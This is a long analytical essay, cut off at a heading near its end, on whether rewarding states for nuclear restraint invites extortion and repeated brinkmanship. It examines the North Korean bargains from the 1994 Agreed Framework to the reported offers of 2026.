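# Whether rewarding restraint invites extortion and repeated brinkmanship

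## The objection and what it claims

Governments sometimes offer another state fuel, money, technology or diplomatic recognition for stopping a dangerous program or never starting one. Much of the experience with such offers comes from efforts to keep states from building nuclear weapons. Critics object that a state rewarded once will revive the danger and ask again, and that other states will begin programs of their own in the hope of being rewarded for stopping them. Critics pressed this objection hardest in the long American argument over the nuclear deals with North Korea, and it would apply equally to an agreement that rewarded states for not developing dangerous AI.

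The argument started with the Agreed Framework of October 1994. The United States promised North Korea two modern nuclear power reactors, plus 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. In return, North Korea froze the reactors and the reprocessing plant that could have given it plutonium for bombs, but it did not have to finish dismantling them until both new reactors were complete.

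### The critics

Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Henry Sokolski, who had handled nonproliferation policy at the Pentagon, attacked that last provision in the Washington Post in March 1997, under a headline about how long Americans would live with blackmail. As the Nautilus Institute's *Assessing the Agreed Framework* (1997) summarizes their case, North Korea might not have to dismantle anything for ten years, and could threaten to restart the program throughout that time. They wanted North Korea to dismantle its plants as the new ones were built, but did not ask Washington to abandon the deal. They questioned why North Korea would agree to dismantle them later, when the United States would have less to withhold.

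An essay that the Hoover Institution published that spring compared the United States to someone who pays a blackmailer for a photograph but leaves him the negative. American officials had expected the unfinished reactors to keep North Korea on good behavior. Two and a half years later, according to the essay, North Korea was instead pressuring the United States by threatening to reopen its old plants whenever work on the new ones stalled.

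The journalist Claudia Rosett widened the charge in 2008 in *The North Korean Nuclear Payola*, published by PJ Media. She argued from ordinary price theory that raising the reward for a behavior leads existing suppliers to produce more of it and draws new suppliers into the market. If a teacher gives candy to a child who kicks his classmates, the other children will try kicking. Rosett called the result nuclear extortion and named Iran as a likely entrant.

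Robert Gates, the U.S. defense secretary, supplied the phrase that stuck on May 30, 2009, days after a North Korean nuclear test. He told a security conference in Singapore that North Korea creates a crisis and everyone else pays to get back to where they were before it. The Associated Press quoted him as saying, "I'm tired of buying the same horse twice." The line is not in his prepared speech, published in the Office of the Secretary of War Public Affairs' *Gates Delivers Keynote Address to Open Asia Security Conference* (2009), where he promised only that Washington would not bend to pressure or provocation. He used the phrase again in Beijing in January 2011. Garamone (2011) reports in *Gates* that he also named what he wanted to see before any new talks, and suggested that North Korea begin by suspending its missile and nuclear tests.

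The critics' objections differ. Gilinsky, Sokolski and Gates object to paying before North Korea has delivered, which could be met by a better-sequenced deal. Rosett's objection is harder to meet, because a large payment at any stage shows others that such a trade is possible.

### Terms

"Blackmail" covers several different things in this quarrel, and it helps to separate them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
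|---|---|---|
| Reward (or inducement) | A benefit that a state receives for stopping a program or not starting one | A neighbor sends fuel oil to a country that shuts its reactor |
| Threat | A pledge to impose a cost unless the other side complies | "Shut the reactor or we will cut off your trade" |
| Coercive assurance | The promise not to carry out the threat if the other side complies | "If you shut it, trade goes on" |
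| Extortion | Creating or enlarging a threat in order to collect payment for withdrawing it | A government starts a reactor that it has no use for, so that it can sell the closure |
| Brinkmanship | Deliberately raising the risk of disaster to win concessions | One of two people in a boat rocks it until the other agrees to row |
| Moral hazard | The effect by which protection or payment makes the behavior in question more likely | Lenders make riskier home loans once taxpayers stand behind them |
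| Latency | The technical capacity to produce a weapon or dangerous system without yet having produced it | A country can separate plutonium but has built no bomb |
| Breakout time | How long a state would need to go from its present position to the prohibited capability | A country that could turn its stored fuel into a bomb in six months has a breakout time of six months |

Extortion is the hardest of these to establish because it depends on motive. In 1997 the Hoover Institution essay still left open whether North Korea was trying to build nuclear weapons or exploiting American fears of them for economic and political gain. In 1993 North Korea said that sanctions would amount to a declaration of war, tested a missile over the Sea of Japan, and then suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. It might have done all this to hold off its enemies while it pursued the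 bomb, or to raise the price of a deal.

Assurances are sometimes mistaken for rewards. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, studies threats against the nuclear programs of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and argues that every coercive threat contains a promise not to punish the target if it complies. He calls this promise coercive assurance and says that "it is neither stick nor carrot; it is the conditionality of the stick." Iraq lacked this assurance in the 1990s. Its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Iraq's complaint was that it saw no way to make the punishment stop, not that nobody had offered it a reward. Pauly therefore objects when scholars classify the lifting of sanctions as a positive inducement, since it ends a punishment.

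Baldwin, in *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, instead defines a reward as any improvement on what the target expected when the other side began trying to influence it. If a man's boat is already rocking, an offer to stop the rocking is a reward. By this test, ending a decades-old embargo rewards a government that expected it to continue, but gives very little to one that expected the embargo to collapse within the year.

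Both usages are defensible, and the one here follows Pauly's. But the objection depends on whether the state ends up better off than if it had never begun the program, a comparison that neither usage makes central. A country that builds a reactor, suffers sanctions for it and then trades the reactor for relief ends up worse off than when it started, and no other state would envy it. The country can come out ahead, however, if the sanctions were punishment for something else. Rosett's main example is Libya, which gave up its nuclear equipment and came out from under sanctions, off the American terrorism list and onto the UN Security Council, without the reforms that she thought those privileges should have required. If she is right, Libya gained from the program, largely because punishments were lifted. She also grants that Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, had Saddam Hussein's fate as a warning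 in 2003, so the Libyan case cannot show what a reward does by itself.

### Three claims

Gates's horse stands for the repetition claim, that a state once paid will renew the threat and ask again. The claim would be supported if a state received everything it bargained for, on time, and revived its program anyway to demand more for the same restraint. It fails if paid states keep their terms for as long as the payer does. Many real disputes will fall somewhere in between, with late deliveries and mutual accusations, and judging them will depend heavily on who stopped performing first. It also matters what the second payment buys. A government that sells a freeze, which only halts further work, and later a rollback, which dismantles what exists, has sold two different things. Baldwin's account gives a reason to expect friction even when both sides act in good faith, because the recipient's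 expectations change. Oil that was a reward in the first year may be something the recipient counts on by the third, so that an interruption then feels like a punishment.

In Rosett's classroom analogy, the children who were watching represent other states. The imitation claim holds that these states, seeing the payment, will start weapons programs to collect one too. It would gain support if new programs clustered after a well-publicized deal, especially among states with no pressing military reason to want the weapon, and if records showed their leaders considering a price. A steady or falling number of new programs would count against it, as would secrecy, since a state seeking payment must eventually reveal its program.

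In the Duck of Minerva's *The Virtues of Bribery* (2005), the political scientist Daniel Nexon defended paying North Korea. He thought the strongest objection was that other countries would imitate it, which he identified as a version of moral hazard, but he doubted that they would. A nuclear program is expensive and puts a country in serious danger, and few governments share the conditions that made North Korea so hard to coerce, such as an enormous army within reach of Seoul and a landscape full of tunnels. Nexon argued from plausibility and did not count cases. He also cited a writer, James Miller, who accepted that others would copy North Korea but favored paying anyway because the United States was rich enough to buy them all off. Miller's position is odd, but it shows that even if payment would invite imitation, that alone does not settle whether to pay.

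The remaining claim, about delay, is that a state expecting a better offer later will refuse an early deal and build first, so the harm comes before anyone has been rewarded. Strong evidence for this would be a government that turns down an offer, advances its program, and then gets more for giving up no more than the original offer required. If states that settle early do as well as those that settle late, waiting has no advantage, which would weaken the claim. Refusals alone prove little, because a government may think the offer is poor or want the weapon more than anything it could be offered. The Hoover Institution essay comes close to the delay claim when it asks why North Korea insisted on nuclear power stations, although conventional ones would have taken perhaps a third of the time. It answers that quick delivery would have obliged North Korea to meet its own commitments quickly,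 and that a slow project let it keep its old plants mothballed as security. This delay comes after signing rather than before, but the reasoning is similar, because a capability keeps its value while the state still has it.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A state may demand a second reward even if no other state copies it, and states may hold out for a better offer even if every signed deal is kept.

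### Compared with what

Pauly remarks that judging whether a threat worked is "fundamentally a counterfactual exercise," because a threat has succeeded only if the target would not have complied without it. Judging the effect of a payment is difficult for the same reason. Moral hazard means an increase over what would have happened without the payment, which nobody observes. If North Korea would have built bombs in any case, its return to building them after a deal does not show that the deal encouraged it.

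In 1994 the alternatives to paying were war, sanctions, or leaving the program alone. The chief of staff of the U.S. Air Force had said he could not tell whether American forces would stop a North Korean attack before it reached Seoul. Eleven years later, Nexon reported that experts expected the United States to win a second Korean war and that millions of South Koreans would probably die in it. Sanctions risked the same war, if North Korea meant what it said about them, and threats generally have a poor record. Pauly cites estimates that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the method of counting. The Hoover essay puts the output of North Korea's small working reactor at about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. Of the two reactors under construction, one would have added ten bombs' worth and the other more than forty. The essay questions whether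 they were as close to completion as officials feared, but even just delaying that much output for a long time would be valuable.

Each claim needs its own comparison. The repetition claim should be tested against how the same state would have behaved without payment. The imitation claim should be tested against a world in which North Korea builds its arsenal without being paid. That world may not be safer, because refusing to pay can also spread weapons through fear. American officials worried that a nuclear North Korea would push Japan toward nuclear weapons. Testing the delay claim requires guessing what a government would have done if it had never expected an offer.

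Defenders of the deals start from these alternatives. Howard Diamond of the Arms Control Association answered Gilinsky and Sokolski in the Washington Post in April 1997 by pointing out that North Korea had stopped producing plutonium before the United States spent anything on fuel oil. He added that North Korea would receive only oil and some large concrete buildings until international inspectors were satisfied about its past nuclear activity. Nexon asked what would have been better, which is the question critics find hardest. The strongest short reply combines these points. The deal halted the dangerous activity at once, every further year of the halt was worth having even if the arrangement later broke down, and the other options looked worse.

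Gilinsky replied, in a rejoinder the Nautilus Institute printed in full, that "there is such a thing as paying too much blackmail." He disputed Diamond's assurance that the deal already tied each step of dismantlement to a step of construction. He was right on the published terms, which did not require North Korea to finish dismantling its plants until the second reactor was complete. He also expected the inspectors' doubts to give way once thousands of jobs depended on the project. Diamond pointed to the plutonium that North Korea had not made and Gilinsky to the plants that still stood, and both were correct. The Hoover essay, though hostile to the deal, concedes that there was probably no peaceful way to stop the plutonium without some compromise of the principle that treaty violators should not be rewarded. That concession gives up the case for never paying, but leaves the size, form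 and timing of the payment in dispute.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the three claims, and each is weak where another is stronger. The North Korean record is long and detailed, but it concerns one unusual country whose motives must be inferred. Pauly could follow Saddam Hussein's reasoning because American forces captured recordings of his meetings; historians have nothing comparable from Pyongyang. Other nuclear cases add only a little evidence. Pauly counts at least twenty-one occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to enforce nonproliferation, a small number from which to separate the effect of rewards from that of threats, and a government that briefly considered a program and dropped it may leave no trace. Formal bargaining models can show when a rewarded state would rather keep its bargain than renew its threat, given assumptions about what each side wants and knows,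 but they cannot show that real governments fit those assumptions. Laboratory experiments, ransom payments and pollution credits offer many more observations and sometimes a proper comparison group, but they involve students, kidnappers and factory owners rather than governments with a country to defend.

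## What North Korea was paid and what it did next

Between 1995 and 2011 the United States gave North Korea about $1.3 billion in aid. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2014), a Congressional Research Service report, lists $708 million of food, $404 million for the Agreed Framework (nearly all of it fuel oil), $146 million of fuel oil under the Six-Party agreements of the 2000s, and $45 million for disabling nuclear plants. Washington presented the food as famine relief, in a country where between 600,000 and 3 million people had starved in the mid-1990s. Without the food, the American reward for nuclear restraint comes to about $595 million. Christopher Lawrence's *Normalization by Other Means* (2020) reports that U.S. allies spent nearly $2 billion more on a power reactor that was never finished.

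The payments belong to a series of bargains, some of which collapsed before anyone had paid anything.

| Bargain | What North Korea threatened or had done | Promised to it | Delivered | What stopped, and for how long | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Threatened to leave the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty; unloaded fuel containing plutonium | Two power reactors, 500,000 tons of oil a year, steps toward normal relations | About $404 million of U.S. aid, mostly oil; one reactor partly built | Plutonium production, for eight years, under inspection | Uranium dispute, end of oil shipments, restart of the plants |
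| Kumchang-ri visits, 1999 | Dug large tunnels that looked like a nuclear site | Food and a farming project | U.S. food aid of 695,000 tons in fiscal 1999, up from 200,000 | Nothing; the tunnels were empty | A second visit in 2000 |
| Missile-test halt, 1999 | Fired a rocket over Japan; sold missiles abroad | Looser U.S. trade sanctions | Partial easing in 2000 | Long-range flight tests, for almost seven years | Missile tests in July 2006 |
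| Six-Party agreements, 2005 and 2007 | Tested a nuclear device in October 2006 | Fuel oil or equivalent goods worth 1 million tons; talks on normal relations | About 745,000 tons; removal from the U.S. terrorism list | Plutonium production, for about 21 months | Rocket launch, expulsion of inspectors, second nuclear test |
| Leap Day deal, 2012 | Continued enriching uranium and testing missiles | 240,000 tons of food | None | Nothing lasting | Rocket launch six weeks later |
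| Summits, 2018–19 | Tested long-range missiles and a powerful nuclear device in 2017 | New relations with the United States; later, talk of investment | Suspension of large U.S.–South Korean exercises | Nuclear and long-range missile tests | Failed summit in Hanoi; long-range launches resumed in 2022 |

### Eight years without plutonium

North Korea's strongest leverage in 1994 was a load of spent fuel. That May it removed about 8,000 fuel rods from the small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, without letting inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) observe. Gary Samore, a U.S. official who defended the deal before the Senate, said the fuel contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. In his 1997 Hoover Institution essay, Gilinsky put a bomb's worth at a little over five kilograms, so this was enough for about five bombs. President Clinton said he would seek UN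 sanctions, and North Korea said it would leave the IAEA. The crisis eased only when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and announced on CNN that he had worked out a deal.

The Agreed Framework left the rods in North Korea for years. Lawrence describes the schedule that the two sides attached to a 1995 supply agreement. North Korea froze its plants at the start and began receiving oil. Once builders had finished most of the non-nuclear work on the first new reactor, North Korea was to open two disputed waste sites, where the IAEA hoped to learn how much plutonium the country had already made. The rods would start to leave the country as the reactor's nuclear parts arrived. North Korea would begin dismantling its old plants only when the first reactor was complete. Construction never reached the stage at which North Korea had to open the waste sites.

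However, the freeze held until December 2002. North Korea kept shut both the small reactor and the reprocessing plant that could extract plutonium from its fuel, and inspectors stayed to watch. At the reactor's usual rate of production, the freeze prevented perhaps eight bombs' worth of plutonium. That is about $50 million of American aid per bomb, or $300 million including the allies' spending on the reactor project.

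Two larger reactors, still under construction in 1994, decayed beyond repair. A North Korean official told American visitors in 2010 that they had become heaps of scrap metal. Lawrence estimates that the full complex would have made about thirty bombs' worth of plutonium a year, well below the Hoover essay's figure of more than fifty, and that North Korea gave up over 98 percent of that production. The percentage matches the reactors' electrical ratings, since the two larger ones account for 250 of the 255 megawatts. But those two had never run, and the estimate assumes that North Korea could have finished them.

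The stored fuel was the deal's weak point, because North Korea reprocessed the rods after the deal collapsed. *North Korea Nuclear Weapons Agreement Falls Short* (Klingner, 2007), a Heritage Foundation paper, put the country's stock at enough material for about ten weapons, up from one or two at the end of the 1990s. The rods could account for more than half of that increase. Gilinsky had warned that the United States was paying a blackmailer who kept the negative, and on this point he was right.

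Gilinsky's main example from the early years was weaker evidence. In September 1996 a North Korean submarine landed armed men in South Korea, and South Koreans died in the fighting that followed. South Korea suspended its work on the reactors and demanded an apology. North Korea threatened to restart its own plants unless the project moved ahead, and the State Department considered offering extra aid in return for a gesture of regret. Gilinsky took this as proof that the project gave North Korea leverage over the United States and not the reverse. Yet North Korea left its plants shut, and the project resumed only after it made a grudging statement that passed for an apology, which suggests that both sides had leverage.

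### Tunnels and missiles

In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri, near Yongbyon. North Korea denied it and asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect the site. In March 1999 it agreed to visits without the cash, while Washington announced more food aid and a potato-growing project and insisted that neither was a payment for access. An American team visited that May and found empty tunnels.

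The food figures fit the critics' account. According to Manyin and Nikitin, American food aid rose from 200,000 tons in fiscal 1998 to 695,000 in 1999, then fell to 265,000 in 2000. Hunger alone could explain a large shipment, but it does not easily explain why aid peaked so briefly in the year of the negotiation. If the food did pay for the visit, the United States bought access to a site where it found no activity to stop. That is an awkward precedent, because it gives a poor government a reason to dig sites that look suspicious. It is harder to show that North Korea dug this one for that reason. Its army builds many underground facilities, and the site was valuable to North Korea mostly because the United States was suspicious of it.

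Extortion is easier to see in the missile talks, which had begun in 1996. North Korea was selling missiles abroad and wanted compensation for stopping. By 2000 its negotiators were asking for $1 billion a year. The United States refused to pay cash, and North Korea never agreed to end the sales. But in September 1999, a year after firing a rocket over Japan, it agreed to suspend long-range flight tests while talks continued, and Washington loosened some trade sanctions. North Korea kept to the suspension until July 2006, long after the talks had lapsed and the Agreed Framework had collapsed. Looser sanctions only eased a punishment, so North Korea held back for nearly seven years without a reward, which a government that restrained itself only when rewarded would not have done.

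The United States also changed the terms of the nuclear deal because of the missile dispute. Manyin and Nikitin report that from 1998 Congress required the president to certify progress in both nuclear and missile negotiations before money could go to KEDO, the consortium that supplied the oil and was building the reactors. The Agreed Framework had put no limits on missiles, so Congress was asking for an additional concession in return for oil the United States had already promised, which is close to what critics accuse North Korea of doing.

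### Uranium and the end of the Framework

Bombs can also use highly enriched uranium, which a country can produce by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. North Korea had promised South Korea in 1992 that it would not enrich uranium, and the Agreed Framework committed it to act on that promise. Its early centrifuge work had stopped after modest studies, and Lawrence dates the revival to 1997, when North Korea began buying equipment.

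By 2002 American intelligence agencies were concluding that North Korea wanted to enrich uranium on a production scale. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote that "this was the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework." *The Domestic Politics of Implementation* (Aoki, 2018), a study of how Washington carried out its deals with North Korea, opens with his remark. In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korean officials and reported that the officials had admitted to the program, which North Korea then denied. KEDO stopped the oil shipments that autumn. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and it soon restarted the reactor and left the Nonproliferation Treaty. KEDO formally ended the reactor project in 2005, and its last foreign workers left the site in January 2006.

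In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies were highly confident North Korea had bought enrichment equipment, but only moderately confident that a production-scale program existed. North Korea removed any doubt that it had a program in November 2010, when it showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon, but that does not establish how far the work had gone by 2002.

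Many critics take the uranium purchases as proof that North Korea never meant to give up the bomb. Within two weeks of the signing, Plunk (1994) had already written in *The Clinton Nuclear Deal with Pyongyang*, a Heritage Foundation paper, that North Korea had probably signed to buy time. He cited its unfulfilled agreements with South Korea and its years of delay in admitting inspectors. Like Gilinsky, he objected that the benefits came first.

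Others agree that North Korea broke its word but say that the United States was already failing to keep its own. Leon Sigal, in a 1998 history of the negotiations, had argued that North Korea cooperated when the United States did and broke promises when the United States broke its own. Robert Gallucci, who led the American delegation in 1994, and his adviser Joel Wit saw the reactor project as the start of a new relationship, which would depend on both sides carrying out the project. Aoki argues that Washington held back partly for domestic reasons. William Perry, the defense secretary in 1994, told her that because of Senate opposition, pursuing normal relations would have been too politically damaging, so the administration did not try. He thought that North Korea would have reciprocated. Aoki does not claim this, and leaves open whether North Korea would have ended its nuclear program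 if the United States had done more of what it promised.

The delivery record supports the complaint about delay. The two governments had aimed to finish the reactors in 2003, but construction had not begun by April 1997, and Gilinsky already thought the first one could not be ready before about 2005. Congress had barred American money for the reactors, and the secretary of state had promised to keep the U.S. contribution to KEDO below $30 million a year. Lawrence argues that this limit put the consortium into debt and made American commitment look weak. According to Manyin and Nikitin, American spending rose from $9.5 million in 1995 to $22 million in 1996 and $25 million in 1997, then exceeded the limit when it doubled to $50 million in 1998. It reached $90.5 million in 2002, though some of the growth may reflect higher oil prices. The shortage of money was worst in the first three years.

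North Korea began buying centrifuge equipment in 1997, after the leanest years of American funding and before any reactor construction, which fits the argument that it was protecting itself against an American failure to deliver. It kept buying as American funding rose, which fits the critics' view. It made a separate decision to restart the plutonium plants, and did so only after the oil had stopped. North Korea therefore broke its promise on uranium while it was being paid, but kept its promise on plutonium until the payments ended. Neither side's account of who broke the deal easily explains both facts.

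### A bribe or a bond

Lawrence thinks that both camps misunderstand what the reactors were for. If North Korea had only wanted electricity, it should have asked for coal- or oil-fired plants, which were cheaper and quicker to build. Instead it insisted on light-water reactors, a type of nuclear reactor that it could not fuel or run without foreign help. It also delayed the talks by disputing whether the reactors would be American, although American and South Korean reactors would have produced the same power.

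His answer begins with the problem of holding each government to a deal. Plutonium was the main reason the United States was negotiating with North Korea. Once North Korea had given it up, the United States could lose interest and break its promises, so a written promise gave little assurance. A reactor gave more, because most of its cost comes during construction and the builders recover their investment only if it runs for decades. It would also need imported fuel, foreign engineers and international insurance. By the time North Korea had nothing left to trade, the other governments would have sunk billions of dollars into its power supply. They would also have leverage over North Korea, since they could shut down much of its industry by withholding fuel. Gallucci told Lawrence that the project would have left the United States "hardwired in."

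On this view, the reactors were useful because they were expensive, even though the expense made them look like an extravagant bribe. A cheap gift can satisfy the recipient, but it shows little about what the giver will do later. This view also explains why North Korea cared who paid. South Korea and Japan bore most of the cost, so the United States could abandon the project in 2002 without losing much of its own money.

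The theory offers an answer to Gilinsky's question about why North Korea would ever dismantle its old plants. Lawrence implies that it would do so because the new reactors would be useless without fuel. But this would give outsiders leverage only if North Korea could use the reactors, and Gilinsky doubted that it could. He wrote that, as a rule of thumb, one generating unit should supply no more than about 5 percent of a grid's capacity. North Korea's grid had less than 10,000 megawatts, and each new reactor would produce 1,000. Lawrence considers the necessary grid upgrade an advantage because North Korea would have needed foreign loans and engineers to carry it out. Mitchell Reiss, who negotiated with North Korea after 1994, told him that Americans would have been "all over that country."

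Lawrence has no access to North Korean archives, so he infers the regime's motives from its bargaining, its public statements and the memories of American officials. The best direct evidence is a 2006 statement in which North Korea's foreign ministry called the reactors "a physical guarantee of confidence building" and did not mention electricity. That fits his theory well, although North Korea had every reason to describe its demand that way. Two of his own sources, Reiss and Samore, disagreed with him, saying that the choice of reactor was a North Korean whim and that North Korean cheating alone had ended the deal. Gilinsky's simpler explanation, that North Korea wanted a slow project, would also account for its preference for reactors over coal plants, so that preference is not evidence for Lawrence's account over Gilinsky's.

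Lawrence's account of the uranium program is a more useful test. He asks why a government determined to build bombs would offer up a nearly complete plutonium industry in 1993, when it had almost no uranium program to replace it. His argument is strong for the two large reactors, because North Korea let them fall to ruin, but weaker for the fuel rods and the small reactor, which it kept and later used. Lawrence regards the centrifuges as a hedge against the deal's collapse. They could equally have been a second program to trade for concessions, and by his own account North Korea later used them to try to draw the Bush administration into talks. An outsider watching the purchases in 1997 could not have told which purpose they served.

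### Selling Yongbyon again

In September 2005 North Korea, the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Russia issued a joint statement linking an end to North Korea's nuclear program with energy aid and better relations. The talks then stalled for more than a year, in part because the U.S. Treasury had acted against a bank in Macau that held $24 million of North Korean funds. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Four months later the same governments agreed that North Korea would shut its Yongbyon plants in return for 50,000 tons of fuel oil, then disable them in return for another 950,000 tons or goods of equal value.

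Klingner called this a reward for bad behavior because North Korea had tested a bomb and then received benefits for returning to an earlier position. The agreement did not specifically address uranium or the weapons North Korea had already made. He noticed that the text avoided the word "freeze," which would have invited comparison with the Clinton deal that the Bush administration had scorned. Some of his other observations help the other side. He wrote that few of the benefits promised in earlier deals had reached North Korea, though he blamed this on North Korea's own conduct. Given the new agreement, he also questioned why Washington had provoked the crisis of 2002 if it was not going to press the uranium issue.

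North Korea did come back to sell Yongbyon a second time, but it accepted less than before rather than steadily raising its price. The million tons of oil it was promised in 2007 equaled only two years' supply under the Agreed Framework. The 2005 statement offered only to discuss a reactor "at the appropriate time," and Klingner was puzzled that North Korea did not insist on one in 2007. North Korea also agreed to do more, since disabling a plant goes further than stopping it, although engineers can reverse the work. The United States did get less in one respect, because North Korea now had bombs and the deal did not cover them.

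Both sides carried out a good part of the agreement. North Korea closed the plants in July 2007, and American specialists supervised as North Korean workers, paid by the State Department, disabled them. By March 2009 the other countries had delivered about 745,000 tons of oil and equivalent goods. The United States, China and Russia had each provided a full share of 200,000 tons. South Korea still owed about 55,000 tons, and Japan had sent nothing because North Korea had not accounted for Japanese citizens its agents had abducted.

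The main dispute was over inspection. The 2007 agreement had left the details of verification for later, and in 2008 Washington pressed for rules that would let inspectors check North Korea's declaration of its nuclear activities. North Korea stopped disabling its plants that August and prepared to restart the reprocessing plant, complaining that the United States had not removed it from the terrorism list. It resumed disabling the plants in October, after Washington removed it from the list. This is the clearest case of a threat to restart winning a concession, although the United States had already agreed to work toward the removal. The talks then failed because the two sides could not agree on written inspection rules, including whether inspectors could take samples.

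Aoki counts the verification and sampling disputes among the cases where American domestic politics affected implementation. But late delivery does not explain the final break well. In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket. After the UN Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors and quit the talks, and in May it tested a second nuclear device. A quarter of the promised aid had still not arrived, but most of that was Japan's share, and Washington was arranging for other countries to supply it.

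### Deals that paid almost nothing

The Leap Day deal counts against both the reading that North Korea acts to get aid and the reading that it acts because the United States is slow to deliver. On February 29, 2012, North Korea agreed to suspend tests and let inspectors monitor a halt to enrichment at Yongbyon, and the United States announced 240,000 tons of food aid. Sixteen days later North Korea said it would launch a satellite, although American officials had reportedly warned during the talks that this would break the deal. It launched in April, and Washington withheld the food. A government that wanted the food would have waited for it to arrive. The United States had had only weeks to start delivering it, so it had not been slow. Kim Jong Il had died in December and his son had just taken power, so the launch may have had more to do with politics in Pyongyang than with the deal.

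North Korea bargained over Yongbyon for a third time in the talks of 2018 and 2019. At Singapore in June 2018, Kim Jong Un and President Trump endorsed the denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula and a new relationship between their countries. Kim had already suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests, and Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea. North Korea later offered to dismantle Yongbyon in return for what it called corresponding measures. South Korea proposed to rebuild the North's railways and connect them to lines running across Asia, at an estimated cost of $35 billion. Lawrence sees the railway plan as another attempt to bind the countries together through a project that is expensive and hard to undo.

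The leaders met again in Hanoi in February 2019 and parted without a deal. Trump said Kim had wanted all the sanctions lifted, while North Korea's foreign minister said his country had asked for only some to be lifted. Lawrence reports that waivers for joint construction projects had been under discussion, and that by most accounts the Americans went back to demanding disarmament first. Either way, the main issue was sanctions relief. The summits provide little evidence about what happens when a state is rewarded, because North Korea never received a sizeable reward.

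### The offers of 2026

North Korea has at least doubled its arsenal since the Hanoi summit. *Trump's renewed outreach to Kim Jong Un stalls* (Hindustan Times) cites a Wall Street Journal estimate of 60 warheads, compared with 20 to 30 in 2019. North Korea also has closer military ties with Russia and describes its nuclear status as irreversible.

South Korea was the first to move toward demanding less of North Korea. According to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee says Trump open to considering phased approach* (2026), President Lee Jae-myung said on June 19 that Trump had agreed to consider his plan to halt North Korea's nuclear and missile programs in the short term and keep denuclearization as a longer-term goal. On August 17, Trump announced that the United States would reduce its exercises with South Korea, citing his good relations with Kim. A *Foreign Affairs* article that Minval Politika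 republished in Russian describes the announcement and mentions no North Korean step in return. Kim's sister replied that she knew of no recent contact between the leaders but her brother remembered Trump fondly.

That month Trump declined to say whether denuclearization was still his aim. A U.S. official then told the Yonhap news agency that policy had not changed, The Korea Times reported in *US official says 'no change' in US policy toward N. Korea* (2026). Former officials were already discussing alternatives. One of them, Anthony Ruggiero, suggested that Trump could offer tacit acceptance of the nuclear program, a peace treaty and an end to the exercises in return for verifiable limits on long-range missiles, according to The Korea Times' *Trump could discuss 'tacit' NK nuke acceptance with Kim in possible summit* (2026).

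In November, Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, said he understood that North Korea would consider a summit only if the United States accepted it as a nuclear power. He thought Trump could hardly agree, given likely opposition in Congress. Stephen Biegun, Trump's former envoy to North Korea, asked what the United States would gain from a meeting held mainly for show. Both remarks appear in The Korea Times' *N. Korea's nuclear power recognition demand could hinder prospects for Trump-Kim summit* (2026).

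Trump's trip to Asia ended without a meeting with Kim. On November 21 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had discussed declaring the Korean War over and opening liaison offices. They had also considered a statement that would ask North Korea to limit nuclear and missile tests, without recognizing it as a nuclear state or demanding that it dismantle its program. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump sought Kim summit before Asia trip* relays the report, along with an official's denial that there had been any push for a summit and a White House statement that its position on denuclearization had not changed. North Korea had reportedly set conditions that Washington could not accept, and one of its diplomats had returned a letter from Trump unopened. A few days later Trump said that he had not been in contact with Kim recently and that denuclearization would be a key topic in any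 talks, according to Jang, in *Trump denies Kim snub as he signals openess to talks*.

The reported ideas look generous compared with the 1994 Agreed Framework, which promised North Korea liaison offices in return for freezing its plutonium plants and agreeing to dismantle them. In 2026, when North Korea had dozens of warheads, officials were apparently considering liaison offices and an end-of-war declaration if it would only limit its tests.

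### What one country can show

This history gives some support to the claim that rewarding restraint invites repeated demands. North Korea returned to sell another halt at the same site, and it threatened to restart its plants in 1996 and 2008 when it thought that others were withholding what they owed. The history does not test the stricter claim that a state will demand more even after receiving everything on time, because no one ever paid North Korea in full. The record also cannot show that payment made North Korea more aggressive, since it expanded its arsenal most after 2009, when American aid had almost stopped. That does not prove that aid would have restrained it, because a government set on building weapons might also have driven the donors away.

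The North Korean record contains only predictions about whether other governments would imitate Pyongyang. Plunk warned in 1994 that Iran might learn to seek benefits first and make concessions later, and Klingner warned in 2007 that the new deal sent Iran and others the wrong signal. Testing those warnings requires evidence about what other governments saw and decided.

The offers of 2026 have made the delay claim more plausible. A state that gave up its program in the 1990s would have had to trust promises that the United States was slow to keep. North Korea built its weapons instead, and American officials now discuss giving it similar benefits for smaller concessions. But it has not accepted those offers, and no one has shown that it built the weapons to obtain them. Weapons deter enemies as well as improve a bargaining position, and Tristan Volpe's theory of nuclear bargaining leverage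 covers only bargaining. In 2026 North Korea reportedly demanded to be accepted as a nuclear power, which suggests that it would rather keep its weapons than trade them for a better offer.

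## When paying a state not to build is a stable bargain

Formal models leave out the late deliveries, changes of government and hidden motives that make the North Korean record hard to interpret. The modeler decides what each side wants and knows, then works out what each would do.

The best-known model of paying a state not to build shows that such deals can work, although William Spaniel set out to prove, as critics argue, that they must fail. In *Bargaining over the Bomb*, Spaniel, who later became a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, recalls watching President Obama urge Iran in 2009 to accept concessions in exchange for ending its nuclear program. He believed then that strong states make concessions only to power, so a state that gave up its route to power would have nothing to bargain with.

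### Butter for bombs

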